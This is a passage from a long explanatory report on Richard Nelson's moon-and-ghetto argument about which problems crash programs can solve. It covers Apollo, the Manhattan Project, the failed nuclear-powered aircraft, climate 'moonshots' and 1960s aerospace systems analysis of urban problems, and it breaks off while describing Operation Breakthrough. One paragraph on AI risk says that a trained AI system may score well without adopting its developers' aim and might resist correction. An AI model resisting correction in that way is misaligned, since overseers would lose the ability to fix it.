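# The Moon-and-Ghetto Argument: Which Problems Yield to Crash Programs, and Whether AI Risk Is One of Them

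## The question Richard Nelson asked

The moon-and-ghetto argument is a claim about which public problems a government can solve by spending heavily against a deadline. It is named after a question from the 1970s, when the American economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that had landed people on the moon could not solve the problems of its poorest city districts. These districts, which Americans of the 1960s called ghettos, were racially segregated, and their problems with income, schooling, housing and crime were hard to separate. Nelson's question has since grown into a general argument about crash programs, which are publicly backed efforts that spend heavily and run approaches in parallel to reach a stated goal by a deadline. The model case is Apollo, the American program that put the first people on the moon in July 1969, and a crash program modeled on it is called a moonshot.

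### Two complaints in the same words

Americans were making the comparison before Nelson wrote about it. Riots in black neighborhoods had turned a long list of city problems into an "urban crisis", and excitement over missiles and rockets led policymakers to try the space program's planning methods on it, which the historian Alexander von Hoffman considers improbable. "If we can put a man on the moon" became a natural way to begin a complaint. People who said this could mean either of two things, and the difference matters for the rest of this report.

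Some meant that the country had its priorities wrong. The Nation's *Space Is Not Black* reported that in May 1969, while Apollo 10 was orbiting the moon, a civil rights group picketed the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston and demanded housing on earth instead of bases on the moon. Senator Edward Kennedy was telling campus audiences much the same. Just before the launch of Apollo 11 that July, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy brought as many as 150 people, including poor black families, to confront the head of NASA, Thomas Paine. Abernathy told Paine that the money would be better spent on feeding people. A year later, the poet and musician Gil Scott-Heron recorded "Whitey on the Moon", a 90-second poem that, according to the history site Bunk, contrasted the cost of the landing with conditions in black city neighborhoods.

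Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon, Many African Americans Sought Economic Justice Instead* recounts Paine's answer to Abernathy. Paine said that poverty "makes the Apollo program look like child's play", and that NASA would hold back the rocket if doing so would solve the problems Abernathy described. Abernathy had been talking about what the country chose to do, and Paine's answer shifted the discussion to what it was able to do. His claim was a convenient one for the head of a space agency to believe, but it could be true whatever his motives were.

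Nelson asked whether the government would have been able to improve schools and reduce crime in the ghetto if Congress had canceled Apollo and spent its whole budget there. For some needs, the money would fairly plainly have helped. Governments know how to buy food and hand it out, so Paine's reply looks weak on hunger, which was Abernathy's subject. It is much stronger on schooling or crime, where it was unclear what the money should buy.

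Both complaints can be right at once, and Nelson later acknowledged the first. In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, Nelson (2002) named unequal resources as an obvious reason why some fields advance faster than others. For example, drug companies do little about certain tropical diseases because they expect little profit in poor countries, and public funding has not made up for this. But Nelson did not think resources could explain all of the unevenness, because many important wants go unmet even though anyone who found a way to meet them could make a good deal of money. A shortage of will is a poor explanation for these cases, since the incentive already exists.

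### Nelson and the three camps

Richard R. Nelson (1930–2025) had first-hand experience of government analysis. He received his doctorate from Yale in 1956, then worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the American military. From 1961 to 1963 he served on the staff of President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, and he then returned to RAND until 1968. He taught at Yale until 1986 and at Columbia until 2005, according to the encyclopedia article *Richard R. Nelson*.

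Economists know Nelson mainly for other work. In a 1959 paper, he showed that basic science brings large returns to society but small ones to whoever pays for it. This became a standard argument for public funding (Knell, *Remembering Three Giants of Innovation Economics*). *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), written with Sidney Winter, described firms as bundles of routines that compete and adapt. It came first in Andrés's ranking of Nelson's publications by citations, with more than 55,000, while the book on the moon and the ghetto did not make the top ten (*A Tribute to Richard Nelson (1930-2025)*, 2025).

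That book followed a rapid growth in federal policy research. RAND economists had brought formal analysis to the Pentagon in 1961, and President Johnson had then ordered the civilian agencies to adopt it. Federal spending on applied social research rose from about $235 million in 1965 to almost $1 billion in 1975, according to figures that the political scientist Edward Banfield collected in *Policy Science as Metaphysical Madness* (1977). Much of the research measured whether the new social programs worked, and the usual finding was that they did not, or did far less than their backers had promised. This summary is Banfield's, and he was hostile to those programs. Still, it helps explain why the question about ability seemed pressing, since the country had by then applied both money and expertise to the ghetto.

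Nelson first treated the question at length in "Intellectualizing about the Moon-Ghetto Metaphor", published in *Policy Sciences* in 1974. Its subtitle describes it as a study of the "current malaise" of rational analysis of social problems, so it was about the analysts at least as much as the ghetto. Three years later, Nelson published *The moon and the ghetto* (Nelson, 1977), a 159-page book in a series of lectures on public policy analysis.

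The diagnosis was roughly that economists, specialists in policy and organization, and technologists each had a partial and often faulty picture of a social problem. Each group worked within its own terms and disputed the validity of the others', which led to what the encyclopedia article calls "internecine policy warfare".

Suppose most of the pupils in a city school read badly. An economist is likely to ask which use of money would buy the largest gain per dollar. An expert on organizations asks who runs the school, whom the principal answers to, and whether teachers have any reason to change. A technologist asks whether anyone has a better way of teaching reading, and would fund research to find one. All three questions are sensible, but the economist can only compare methods that somebody has already thought of, the organization expert may rearrange a system in which nobody knows how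 to teach these children any better, and the technologist's new method may go unused in a school that has no reason to adopt it. If each of them takes their own question for the whole problem, each will think the other two have missed the point.

The same process mixes facts and values. Somebody had to decide what counts as a gain in the economist's comparison. If the measure is a reading test, the analyst has already decided, probably without saying so, that test scores matter more than whether children stay in school or like it there. Amar Bhide, in *Celebrating Richard “Dick” Nelson*, identifies this as one of the book's most important points. The analyst is supposed only to compare means to ends that an elected official has chosen, but cannot help choosing ends as well. When experts argue about "what works", they may therefore be arguing about what people want, in technical language that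 voters are unlikely to follow.

Nelson recommended open-minded dialogue among the camps and a sequential, experimental approach to hard problems. A crash program fixes its goal and deadline at the start. Someone following Nelson's advice would try a change on a modest scale, look at what happened, and only then choose the next step, perhaps revising the goal along the way. BETA's *Tribute to Dick Nelson (1930-2025)* (2025) quotes Nelson's 1959 paper on basic science, which called "the loose defining of goals" a rational adaptation to great uncertainty. The 1977 advice seems to apply the same idea to urban problems.

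Banfield, writing in the same year, gave reasons to doubt that this would work, at least for formal experiments. Six controlled social experiments had together cost $162 million, while one after-the-fact evaluation of Head Start, the federal preschool program, had cost $585,000. An experiment took several years, by which time the situation had usually changed, and it could not reliably measure long-run effects. A trial of a guaranteed income might show that adults kept working, but not how their children would behave as adults after growing up with the guarantee. Banfield also could not think of a single program that officials had ended, or even very substantially revised, because of an evaluation, and he expected them to ignore experiments just as easily.

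These are serious objections, though they apply more to large formal trials than to informally trying one thing after another. A harder objection follows from Nelson's 2002 observation that teaching methods that succeed in one school have repeatedly failed to transfer to others, because nobody can specify exactly what made them succeed. If so, a long series of experiments in education may add up to little. Nelson's 1977 remedy seems to need some of the same conditions whose absence made the ghetto's problems hard to solve.

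Banfield concluded, more pessimistically, that most social problems are "difficulties to be coped with" rather than puzzles with solutions, and that coping with them takes the practical judgment of politicians. Nelson and Banfield agreed that the methods behind the great technical successes did not carry over to social problems, but they disagreed about whether anything could take their place.

### The argument in four premises

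Later writers have used Nelson's question to sort problems into those like the moon landing and those like the ghetto. To do so, they have to explain what made the moon landing easier, and their explanations come down to four conditions. The list below is reconstructed from several authors, not quoted from Nelson.

1. **A bounded goal.** A crash program can plan its work, divide it up and finish it only if the task has edges, so that people can complete it without having to change the society around it.
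2. **An available technical fix.** Money and parallel effort bring quick results only if existing know-how puts within reach some device, substance or procedure that would remove most of the problem without first changing how people behave or how institutions work.
3. **A clear criterion of success.** A program can drop its failures and build on its successes only if the people running it can tell, fairly soon and without much dispute, which are which.
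4. **Agreement on ends.** A program keeps its funding and its helpers long enough to finish only if the people whose cooperation it needs want the same result.

*Conclusion:* where one of these conditions fails, money and urgency do not help in the way they helped Apollo.

Each premise describes something a crash program needs, but a program that meets all four conditions can still fail through bad management or bad luck. The conclusion is only that, where a condition is missing, doubling the budget and setting a date will not bring the solution closer in the way they did for the moon. Money can still do a great deal of good in those cases, by relieving hardship or by paying for research that might one day supply a technical fix. Nor does it follow that a missing condition will always be missing.

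The conditions also depend on one another. People who want different things from a school will disagree about whether it is succeeding, so a problem that fails the fourth condition tends to fail the third as well. This makes it risky to score a problem on each condition separately and add up the scores.

Agreement on ends was probably part of Richard Nelson's original argument, since the early diagnosis included the confusion of facts with values. *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?*, a 2021 book review in Issues in Science and Technology by John P. Nelson, a different scholar with the same surname, credits the 1977 book with the view that society lacked strong know-how for problems so entangled with social and economic life. According to the review, the book also held that such know-how is hard to build without promising lines of inquiry and some agreement on what the problem is and what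 success would be. That covers the second condition in a general form and much of the third.

Nelson later sharpened the argument. In 2002 he argued that know-how advances where people can isolate a practice, repeat it and judge the results reliably, and *Progress in Know-How* (Sarewitz and Nelson, 2008) returned to the origins and limits of such progress. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011), the question shifted from quarrels among experts to why technology has advanced so unevenly, with great gains against disease and very little progress in how people educate children. The paper also includes global warming among the problems for which the world badly needs new technology and has struggled to produce it.

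The bounded goal is the most recent condition to be listed separately. John P. Nelson, giving his own view rather than summarizing the 1977 book, attributes Apollo's success partly to "a well-bounded physical task" that threatened no powerful American interest, and to a political consensus of a kind seen only in hot or cold wars. Banfield had made a similar argument in 1977 about operations research, the mathematical planning that had served the military well in the Second World War. He held that it worked only when the objectives were well defined, a model with measurable quantities described the operation, and current practice left plenty of room for improvement. These requirements overlap with the first three conditions but don't quite match any of them. The argument is somewhat stronger because two critics with different politics arrived at similar lists, though both were looking back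 at the same few successes and disappointments.

### Advanced AI and alignment

People now propose crash programs for the risk from advanced AI, which is the chance that AI systems at least as capable as people at most intellectual work will do harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction or a lasting loss of human control over events. Part of the worry comes from how developers make these systems. They use an automatic procedure, called training, that adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its outputs score well on examples and ratings, rather than writing out its behavior line by line. A system can score well without having taken on the aim its developers had in mind, much as a student can pass examinations without learning the subject, and a very capable system with the wrong aim might resist correction. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers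 or users intend. Success at alignment would not settle whose intentions and values should count. Nor would it remove societal AI risk, the harm that can arise from how people, firms, states and many AI systems interact even when every system follows its instructions. For example, two rival armies could each hand decisions to perfectly obedient machines and end up in a war that neither government wanted.

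## Bounded goals: Apollo and the Manhattan Project against climate change

A bounded goal is an end state that one organization can reach and then stop. Reducing crime has no end state, because there is always more crime to reduce. Eliminating a country's carbon emissions has one, but no single organization can reach it, and the country would then have to keep emissions at zero. Apollo's goal of landing people on the moon and bringing them home was bounded, and so was the goal of the Manhattan Project, America's secret program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Foray, Mowery and Nelson point out in *Public R&D and social challenges* (2012) that each program ended because it had reached its technical objective. Apollo made five more landings after the first, and the Army assembled a few more bombs after Japan's surrender, but it was clear in both cases that the goal had been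 met.

### What the two programs had in common

*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), written for Congress, compares the two efforts with federally funded energy research since the 1973 oil crisis. The costs below are in 2008 dollars.

| Program | Fiscal years | Total cost | Average per year | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
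|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | 5 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | 14 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Federal energy research, 1974–2008 | 35 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research in its best-funded years, 1975–80 | 6 | $40 billion | $7 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

These figures are approximate. NASA has published two totals for Apollo, $19.4 billion and $25.4 billion (not adjusted for inflation), probably because some analysts include later uses of the same spacecraft.

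In the late 1970s the government spent as much per year on energy research as it had on Apollo, and by 2008 it had spent more in total, yet people generally regard the energy programs as less successful. Money may explain some of the difference, since energy research at its peak took up only about a quarter as large a share of the economy as Apollo did, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Other features of the two crash programs suggest further reasons.

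The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single sponsor that was also the user. The military wanted a bomb and NASA wanted a spacecraft, so neither had to persuade anyone else to buy the result. Neither project had to wait for a scientific discovery. Physicists had found nuclear fission in 1938, and a team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, the same month President Roosevelt gave final approval to build the bomb. Apollo's engineers already knew the laws that govern a flight to the moon. Both projects still required a great deal of hard engineering, but the people in charge knew roughly what they had to build. Mowery, Nelson and Martin, in *Technology policy and global warming*, quote an earlier paper on HIV vaccines, which considered a centralized "mission mode" suitable only when the way forward is fairly clear. When it is unclear, a central office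 may shut out the people who would have found a better path.

The Manhattan Project dealt with the uncertainty that remained by trying more than one approach at once. Its managers did not know which bomb fuel they could produce in time, so they built uranium plants in Tennessee and plutonium plants in Washington State simultaneously. This is wasteful unless time matters much more than money, as it did during the war. An early estimate put the cost at about $148 million through 1944, but the government had spent $2.2 billion by the end of 1946. When members of Congress asked about the project, the Secretary of War discouraged them. In February 1944 the congressional leadership gave the War Department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check", without knowing what it was for. The companies that did the work took little financial risk. According to Yang and Oppenheimer (2007), in *A “Manhattan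 Project” for climate change?*, the government agreed to cover all their costs and pay a fee on top.

Apollo was a public program, so Congress could cut its budget, and began cutting it as early as 1964. But its backers did not have to show that the landing would pay for itself. Arms Control Wonk's *The Moon Race* (2012), drawing on a book by the space historian John Logsdon, reports that President Kennedy's advisers repeatedly told him that neither science nor national security could justify the expense. The purpose was national prestige, and a cheaper program that arrived second would not have served it.

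Each program also had a deadline. The bomb had to be ready before Germany's, and the landing had to happen before the end of the 1960s. Both rivals turned out to be barely competing, though the Americans learned this about Germany's bomb program only after Germany had surrendered. The deadlines were still useful because they gave managers a reason to settle arguments and move on.

Perhaps most important, few outsiders had to change what they did. The thousands of firms and several hundred thousand workers involved were paid to take part. Apollo 11 could reach the moon without any household replacing its furnace or any established industry risking its market.

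Stine's comparison suggests that the two problems had clear bounds because officials set them. In 1961 they were worried about Soviet dominance in space, which is as ill-defined as most policy problems, and they made a moon landing stand in for the larger aim of countering it. NASA's list of Apollo's goals began with landing Americans on the moon and returning them safely, but it also included "preeminence in space", which has no endpoint.

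Logsdon, who admired Apollo, concluded that it was a "dead-end undertaking" that left NASA in an identity crisis for four decades. The Manhattan Project built the bomb in under four years, and governments have been trying to manage the resulting danger ever since. A bounded goal makes a crash program possible, but reaching that goal may do little to address the concern that led people to choose it.

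### Why climate change is a different task

From the late 1990s, academics, politicians and newspaper columnists called for a Manhattan Project or an Apollo program against global warming. Richard Nelson, who co-wrote both Mowery and colleagues' essay and Foray and colleagues' later article, thought this was a mistake. He and his colleagues agreed that global warming was dangerous and wanted strong government support for new technology, but they objected to copying those two programs because they expected that to waste money.

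The most obvious difference is the number of users. Technologies that cut emissions range from wind turbines to car engines, and the people who decide whether to use them include power companies, drivers and dairy farmers in every country, many of whom will have contributed nothing to the research. Inventing a better low-carbon boiler is therefore only part of a laboratory's goal, because the boiler won't cut emissions much until millions of people install it.

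These users will compare the new device with the one they already have, so cost becomes central. The comparison is usually unfair to the new device. Mowery and colleagues explain that the first versions of an important technology tend to be expensive and unreliable, as the mainframe computers of the 1950s were, and become cheap and dependable through years of small improvements. Many of these improvements come from "learning in use", in which operators find out what breaks and how to run the technology for less. The technology therefore needs early buyers in order to mature, even though buyers want a mature product. NASA did not have this difficulty, because the Saturn V rocket did not have to compete with anything on cost.

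Replacement is also slow. Cars last a decade or more and power plants about half a century, according to *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* in Issues in Science and Technology, so even an excellent new design would take decades to displace existing ones. Henderson and Newell cite an International Energy Agency projection that the world would need about $26 trillion of investment in energy supply between 2008 and 2030 just to meet growing demand, more than 250 times the cost of Apollo. No government could pay that much as the sole customer, so most of the money has to come from firms and households with their own reasons for spending it.

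Solar panels have since become far cheaper, in a way that fits this analysis quite well. Governments, including Germany's, subsidized early buyers, factories grew, and many manufacturers cut costs a little at a time, with no single breakthrough made to meet a deadline.

Yang and Oppenheimer described the economic problem as two market failures. Firms invest too little in research because competitors can copy much of what they learn, and buyers have little reason to choose clean technology because nobody charges them for the damage that emissions do. A crash program addresses the research failure through what economists call "technology push", but it doesn't change buyers' incentives. To change those, Yang and Oppenheimer recommended "demand pull", in which the government taxes emissions, or caps them and lets firms trade permits, so that people want the clean product and companies compete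 to invent it.

Yang and Oppenheimer's main evidence is the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980 to support large plants making substitutes for imported oil. Senator J. Bennett Johnston predicted that historians would rank its achievements with the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Oil prices then fell, private demand for synthetic fuel disappeared, and the corporation closed in 1986. Yang and Oppenheimer simplify the case somewhat, since Stine also blames environmental problems, poor management and a lack of support from the Reagan administration. South Africa's synthetic fuel program did produce fuel on a large scale, but there the government ordered oil companies to shut down some of their refining capacity and bought most of the program's output. This gave the program a guaranteed customer, as Apollo had, through a degree of control over industry that few democracies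 would accept.

Demand pull also has difficulties. Voters have to accept higher prices, and coal and oil companies have every reason to resist a policy that threatens them. The American attempt to set up a national market in emission permits failed in Congress. A "technology first" policy was appealing because it seemed to avoid this fight, but *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* argues that it mostly shifts the fight to how the government finds the money and which firms it supports. If the policy works, coal and oil still lose. So neither approach gives climate policy the freedom from outside interests that Apollo had.

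Some of the disagreement is over what "an Apollo program" means. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stimulating Innovation in Energy Technology* argues for a large federal program with the "size and scope, although not the form" of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Yang and Oppenheimer also thought that spending on the Manhattan Project's scale might be appropriate. People who ask for an Apollo program for energy often mean only that the government should spend a lot and take the matter seriously, and Nelson's argument doesn't count against that.

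### The nuclear-powered aircraft

A bounded goal is not enough to guarantee success. The United States began work on a nuclear-powered aircraft in May 1946 but still did not have one by the 1960s. A bomber carrying a small reactor could in principle stay in the air for days without refueling. Early studies at Oak Ridge, a government nuclear laboratory in Tennessee, found such an aircraft feasible, according to the Air Force Materiel Command. Scientists the government consulted in 1948 were more guarded, and thought nuclear flight would probably take about 15 years and cost well over a billion dollars.

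The program resembled the Manhattan Project in several ways. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear work, paid nearly all the costs, and the Air Force would have been the user. Contractors had their costs covered and received a fixed fee. No member of the public had to do anything differently. The government also backed two designs at once:

- General Electric worked on a "direct cycle", in which the engine forced air through the reactor, where it heated up before rushing out of the back.
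- Pratt & Whitney worked on an "indirect cycle", in which liquid metal carried heat from the reactor to radiators inside the jet engine.

By June 1961 the nuclear aircraft program had cost about $1.04 billion, roughly half the cost of the Manhattan Project without adjusting for inflation. No aircraft had flown on nuclear power, and nobody had built a prototype. Kennedy canceled the program in March 1961, two months before he asked Congress for a moon landing. He told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was "still very remote", and that even a first experimental flight would cost at least another billion dollars.

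The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published a long review of what had gone wrong. It listed eight successive versions of the program between 1952 and 1961, from a flight demonstration to a full weapon system to research on reactors. In January 1957 officials dropped flight from the objectives, and by April they had put it back. Buildings worth about $17 million saw little or no use. The largest was an $8 million test facility in Idaho that included a hangar. The Atomic Energy Commission finished it in July 1959, seven months after its commissioners had decided that the aircraft could not fly from that site.

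Aviation Week's *Reorientations Hampered Anp Program* (1963) read the review as showing that constant changes of direction had doomed the program. The auditors wrote only that such a complex effort needed some stability in its objectives, and did not examine whether the changes had been justified. The Air Force replied that the goal kept shifting because officials repeatedly compared what the technology could do with what the military needed. If that is right, the changes of direction were at least partly a symptom of the program's problems.

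The underlying problem was that an aircraft reactor has to be very hot and very light, yet carry enough shielding to protect the crew from radiation. General Electric later acknowledged that its design required "vast improvements in existing technology". The direct-cycle reactor was large and needed a heavy shield, because heating air directly takes a large surface. The indirect cycle promised a smaller reactor, but in November 1959, 13 years into the effort, it still depended on a coolant that nobody had used in a reactor, a new alloy, and a contractor that had never built or operated a reactor. General Electric did eventually start two jet engines on the ground and run them on nuclear heat alone, but Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, had judged in 1959 that the program was still at least four years from an engine that could "just barely fly".

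It is debatable whether the goal was bounded. Flying an aircraft on nuclear power certainly was, and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the Air Force's chief of staff and General Electric all wanted to do that first and improve the design later. York opposed them because he thought an early flight would delay a *useful* aircraft. Each year a nuclear bomber had to do more to be useful, because conventional bombers were improving and ballistic missiles were arriving. The Joint Chiefs of Staff could not name a specific military requirement for one. The value of a moon landing did not depend on beating an alternative that improved every year.

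Both readings count against the idea that a bounded goal is enough for a program to succeed. If the goal was flight, the program had a bounded goal but lacked the technology to reach it within an acceptable time and cost. If the goal was a useful bomber, its sponsors had no fixed end state, even though the task was purely technical and they controlled every part of it. The technical shortfall was probably the deeper cause of the failure, because the military would soon have found a use for a light, powerful reactor in 1955.

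### Can a large problem be cut into bounded ones?

The economist Mariana Mazzucato gave the best-known reply to this kind of skepticism in *Mission Economy* (2021), where she argued that governments should tackle large social challenges in the spirit of Apollo. Her method, set out in the 2017 RSA report *Mission-Oriented Innovation Policy*, divides a "grand challenge" such as climate change into concrete missions, each with a verifiable target and a deadline, rather than treating it as a single moonshot. The European Union, which Mazzucato advised, has since adopted one such mission, to make 100 cities climate-neutral by 2030.

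The history of Apollo gives her some support. Policymakers chose the moon landing as a specific goal in response to a much vaguer worry about Soviet power, so they can partly set a problem's boundaries themselves. She also accepts that today's challenges are social as well as technological, and she expects missions to involve many organizations rather than one agency.

Congress had considered a similar division of energy policy in 2009. The New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence bill, which Stine describes, listed seven targets, including a solar plant that could supply at least 300 megawatts at ten cents or less per kilowatt-hour, alternative-technology cars that cost at most 10 percent more than comparable models, and a working fusion reactor. These are much clearer than "clean, affordable and reliable energy". But fusion, like the nuclear aircraft, had a clear goal and no known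 way to reach it soon, and manufacturers could have met the car target without anyone buying the cars. The bill's supporters also offered it as a replacement for that year's main climate bill, which would have capped emissions. The House rejected the swap by 256 votes to 172. Yang and Oppenheimer had warned of this danger two years earlier, that talk of a Manhattan Project would become an alternative to regulation.

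The example points to the main weakness in Mazzucato's reply. The technical parts of a social problem are the easiest to bound, and the parts left over are often what made the problem hard. John P. Nelson observed that Apollo threatened no powerful American interest. A task that does threaten such interests will still threaten them after it is divided into smaller pieces. The goal of a climate-neutral city has a deadline and a measure of success, but the city government does not own most of the buildings and cars that produce the emissions, so it still has to win over landlords, drivers and gas companies.

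Writing a checkable target can also be harder than it sounds, even for a small mission that seems well suited to one. The organizers of the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, a prize for highly fuel-efficient cars, had to revise the criteria for winning several times, according to research that Foray and colleagues summarize. Foray and colleagues favor long-term support for many technologies over a search for one breakthrough, and they expect the most promising paths to remain uncertain for a long time.

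Some doubts about moonshots predate the book but also apply to it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* argues that moonshots are unique historical events rather than a class of policy, in which case the success of Apollo is weak evidence about the next one. It also describes how, after Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, between 1998 and 2003, spending leveled off, the share of grant applications that succeeded fell from 30 to 12 percent, and many young scientists attracted by the boom could not find permanent research posts. A surge followed by a sharp decline is reasonable for a program that finishes its job, as the Manhattan Project did, but in a field where the work never finishes, the decline can leave people unable to continue their careers in it.

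Dividing a problem can still be useful despite these criticisms. A mission that makes clean power much cheaper also shrinks the remaining political problem, because some owners will then switch for their own reasons and a carbon tax will cost everyone else less. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* recommends technology policy for roughly these reasons, as one part of a strategy rather than a substitute for the rest. How much such a policy can achieve depends on what the new technology has to displace. A cheap wind farm may easily outcompete an unbuilt coal plant, but it has a harder time displacing one whose owner has already paid for it.

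## The attempt to run cities with aerospace methods

If Apollo succeeded mainly because its goal was bounded, its managers' methods should have achieved much less on problems without clear limits. But many officials in the 1960s thought the space program had found a better way to tackle large problems of any kind, and they hired aerospace companies and former NASA managers to try it on crime, traffic, garbage and housing. Senator Gaylord Nelson told Congress in 1965 that the specialist who could put a man in space ought to be able to "figure out a way to keep him out of jail". Ida Hoos, a sociologist at the University of California's Space Sciences Laboratory, quotes the speech as typical of the time in *Systems Analysis as a Technique for Solving Social Problems* (1968). She watched the first of these experiments closely and became a leading critic of them.

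### How systems analysis works

The main method was systems analysis, which RAND developed in the late 1940s from wartime operations research. As Quade (1972) describes it in *Systems Analysis*, an analyst works out what a decision should achieve and lists different ways to achieve it. The analyst then builds a model, a simplified and usually mathematical description, to predict what each option would cost and how far it would meet the objective. Finally, the analyst compares the predictions to see which option looks best.

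These methods suited New York City's water supply well. The city wanted a large addition to the system, and analysts used a computer model to test hundreds of layouts. They found that a better design could cost up to half less than the engineers' original proposal. Budget limits kept the city from building the best design, but according to Quade, the city still saved about $100 million.

Juvenile delinquency is harder to model. Quade lists education, payments to families, police surveillance and slum clearance as possible ways to reduce it. Engineers can calculate how water will flow through a planned pipe, but no comparable theory predicts how many offenses a new school will prevent. People also disagree about how much surveillance they would accept in return for less crime.

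The method's supporters knew that objectives could be unclear. Charles Hitch, one of its founders, wrote that RAND had never begun a major study with satisfactory objectives, and he considered finding them part of the work. Quade likewise thought a major part of the job might be determining what a policymaker *should* want. This makes the method more flexible than its critics sometimes acknowledged, but it also lets an analyst make political choices, which was one of Richard Nelson's complaints about policy analysis.

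Other supporters were less cautious. Simon Ramo, an engineer who co-founded the aerospace company TRW, wrote a book offering the systems approach as a source of "fresh solutions to social problems". According to a Caltech review, Ramo believed that complex technical problems and social problems were similar enough for the same techniques to work on both.

### Four studies for California

California tried this first. The Pentagon cut its missile orders in 1963 and 1964, which threatened the state's large defense industry, and Governor Edmund Brown wanted new work for its engineers. He also suggested that the know-how for reaching the moon could help Dad get to work on time. In late 1964 and early 1965 the state signed four contracts worth about $100,000 each. Weidenbaum (1969), in *Diversification Into Civilian Public Sector Markets*, describes what it asked for:

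- Lockheed was to design a statewide system for handling government information and plan how to introduce it.
- North American Aviation was to set out the work needed for a systems approach to transportation.
- Aerojet-General was to judge whether the systems approach suited waste management, and to find analytical tools for it.
- Space-General, an Aerojet subsidiary, was to test the approach on social problems and recommend a program for preventing and controlling crime and delinquency.

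Each company spent more than its fee and delivered a report. All four reports recommended further programs costing at least $1 million a year, and by April 1969 nobody had carried out any of them. Weidenbaum thinks this was partly because much of the original money had come from the federal government.

The studies led to further work, but the state had asked how to control crime and went on to buy mostly better ways of keeping records. California had spent $440,000 on the first studies and related consulting. It then received about $1 million in federal funds for five more, on subjects including criminal justice records, waste disposal data and public assistance. Most of that money also went to defense and space companies. Aerojet won two more state contracts, though neither directly continued its earlier work, and was soon building a computer system for checking teachers' credentials. Weidenbaum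 found that by 1969 aerospace and electronics firms were having their greatest success in government with computers and information handling.

Critics complained that the reports contained wrong or incomplete data, showed little knowledge of earlier research, and made many politically naive recommendations. One aerospace company president had said that warning an army of a germ attack was "basically no different from creating a system to control juvenile delinquency". Harold Walt, a senior state official who dealt with the contracts, was more positive. He valued what industry had learned about the state's problems and what the state had learned about industry's abilities. This benefit was real but modest compared with what the studies were meant to achieve.

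### Ida Hoos's critique

Some of Hoos's criticism is about the people who did the work. *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems* (Hoos, 1967) describes a typical five-man team in which one engineer might become "chief of socio-economic studies" and another a demography specialist, although neither had studied the subject beyond an undergraduate minor. The crime team also had only six months to do its work. The companies hired outside specialists as consultants but seldom reflected their advice in the final reports. Hoos thought the engineers "mistook their own ignorance for objectivity" and did not notice when they were repeating ideas that others had already disproved.

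In 1968 she also gave three reasons why social systems would be hard to analyze this way, even for better teams with more time. First, people cannot agree on what the system is. Welfare, for example, looks different to an administrator and a recipient, and an analyst has to decide whether it includes the failures of schools and hospitals. Second, nobody ever finishes solving a problem like health or transportation, so a study ends when its funding runs out. Third, no answer is simply right or wrong, so an analyst may concentrate on whatever is easiest to count.

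She also noticed that bad studies had few consequences for anyone. A company hired to build a rocket had to deliver one that met the specifications, but a company hired to study crime only had to deliver the study on time. The officials who had ordered the study didn't want to admit they had wasted public money, so they praised it, and sometimes gave it to a handpicked task force that could be trusted to bury it. The company then cited the study as experience when bidding for the next contract. Under these conditions, analysts would have had trouble improving their methods even on problems where improvement was possible.

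Hoos extended the argument in her book *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972), which draws on studies of health, education, welfare and crime, according to UC Press. By then she was also criticizing long-range forecasting. *Futurology and the future of systems analysis*, a chapter later reprinted on its own, argues that a design for the future reveals more about its designer than about coming social changes. Hoos concluded that the techniques were not "appropriate to deal with problems which are essentially human and social", and saw little promise in the way they were developing.

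The book's conclusion is harsher than that of her first paper, which allowed that California's experience might be poor workmanship or the first faltering steps in a worthwhile direction. Graham Mathieson, a British defense analyst who introduced the reprint, admired many of her ideas but found the later pages "too polemical, even vitriolic", with fewer references as the tone sharpened. Her early papers also often describe a typical bad study without naming it, so it is difficult to check how typical it was. Still, her account of California agrees on the main points with that of Weidenbaum, who was considerably more hopeful about the companies.

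The historian Jennifer Light's *From Warfare to Welfare* (2003) later placed these studies within a longer exchange between the military and the cities, tracing how systems analysis, computer simulation and satellite reconnaissance moved from defense work into city planning. In Light's account, the exchange continued despite disappointing results partly because defense organizations found new customers and city officials gained some of the prestige of military science. People also moved into urban work. ARCCA Digest's *Looking Back at Operation BREAKTHROUGH* mentions a developer of the intercontinental missile who founded a consulting firm for urban problems, and the NASA administrator Harold Finger, who went to work on housing.

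### Operation Breakthrough

Finger's new job was a more demanding test of aerospace methods, because the government wanted houses as well as a report. A 1968 law had set a target of 26 million new homes in ten years, including 6 million for people on low and moderate incomes. The country's largest builder then completed only about 6,800 a year. George Romney, the secretary of housing and urban development, announced Operation Breakthrough in May 1969 and put Finger in charge of it. *Inside the Space-Age Bid To Build Millions of Homes in Factories* (Mortice, 2026) calls the program a moonshot and describes Finger as a rocket scientist with expertise in nuclear propulsion.

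The idea was to build homes in factories. HUD's *Operation Breakthrough Phase I DDHS* quotes Finger as saying that no builder produced enough houses to cut costs by buying materials and scheduling labor efficiently. Customers ordered houses one or a few at a time, so the industry stayed fragmented. If the government could gather enough demand in one place, a factory would be worth building and each house should become cheaper.

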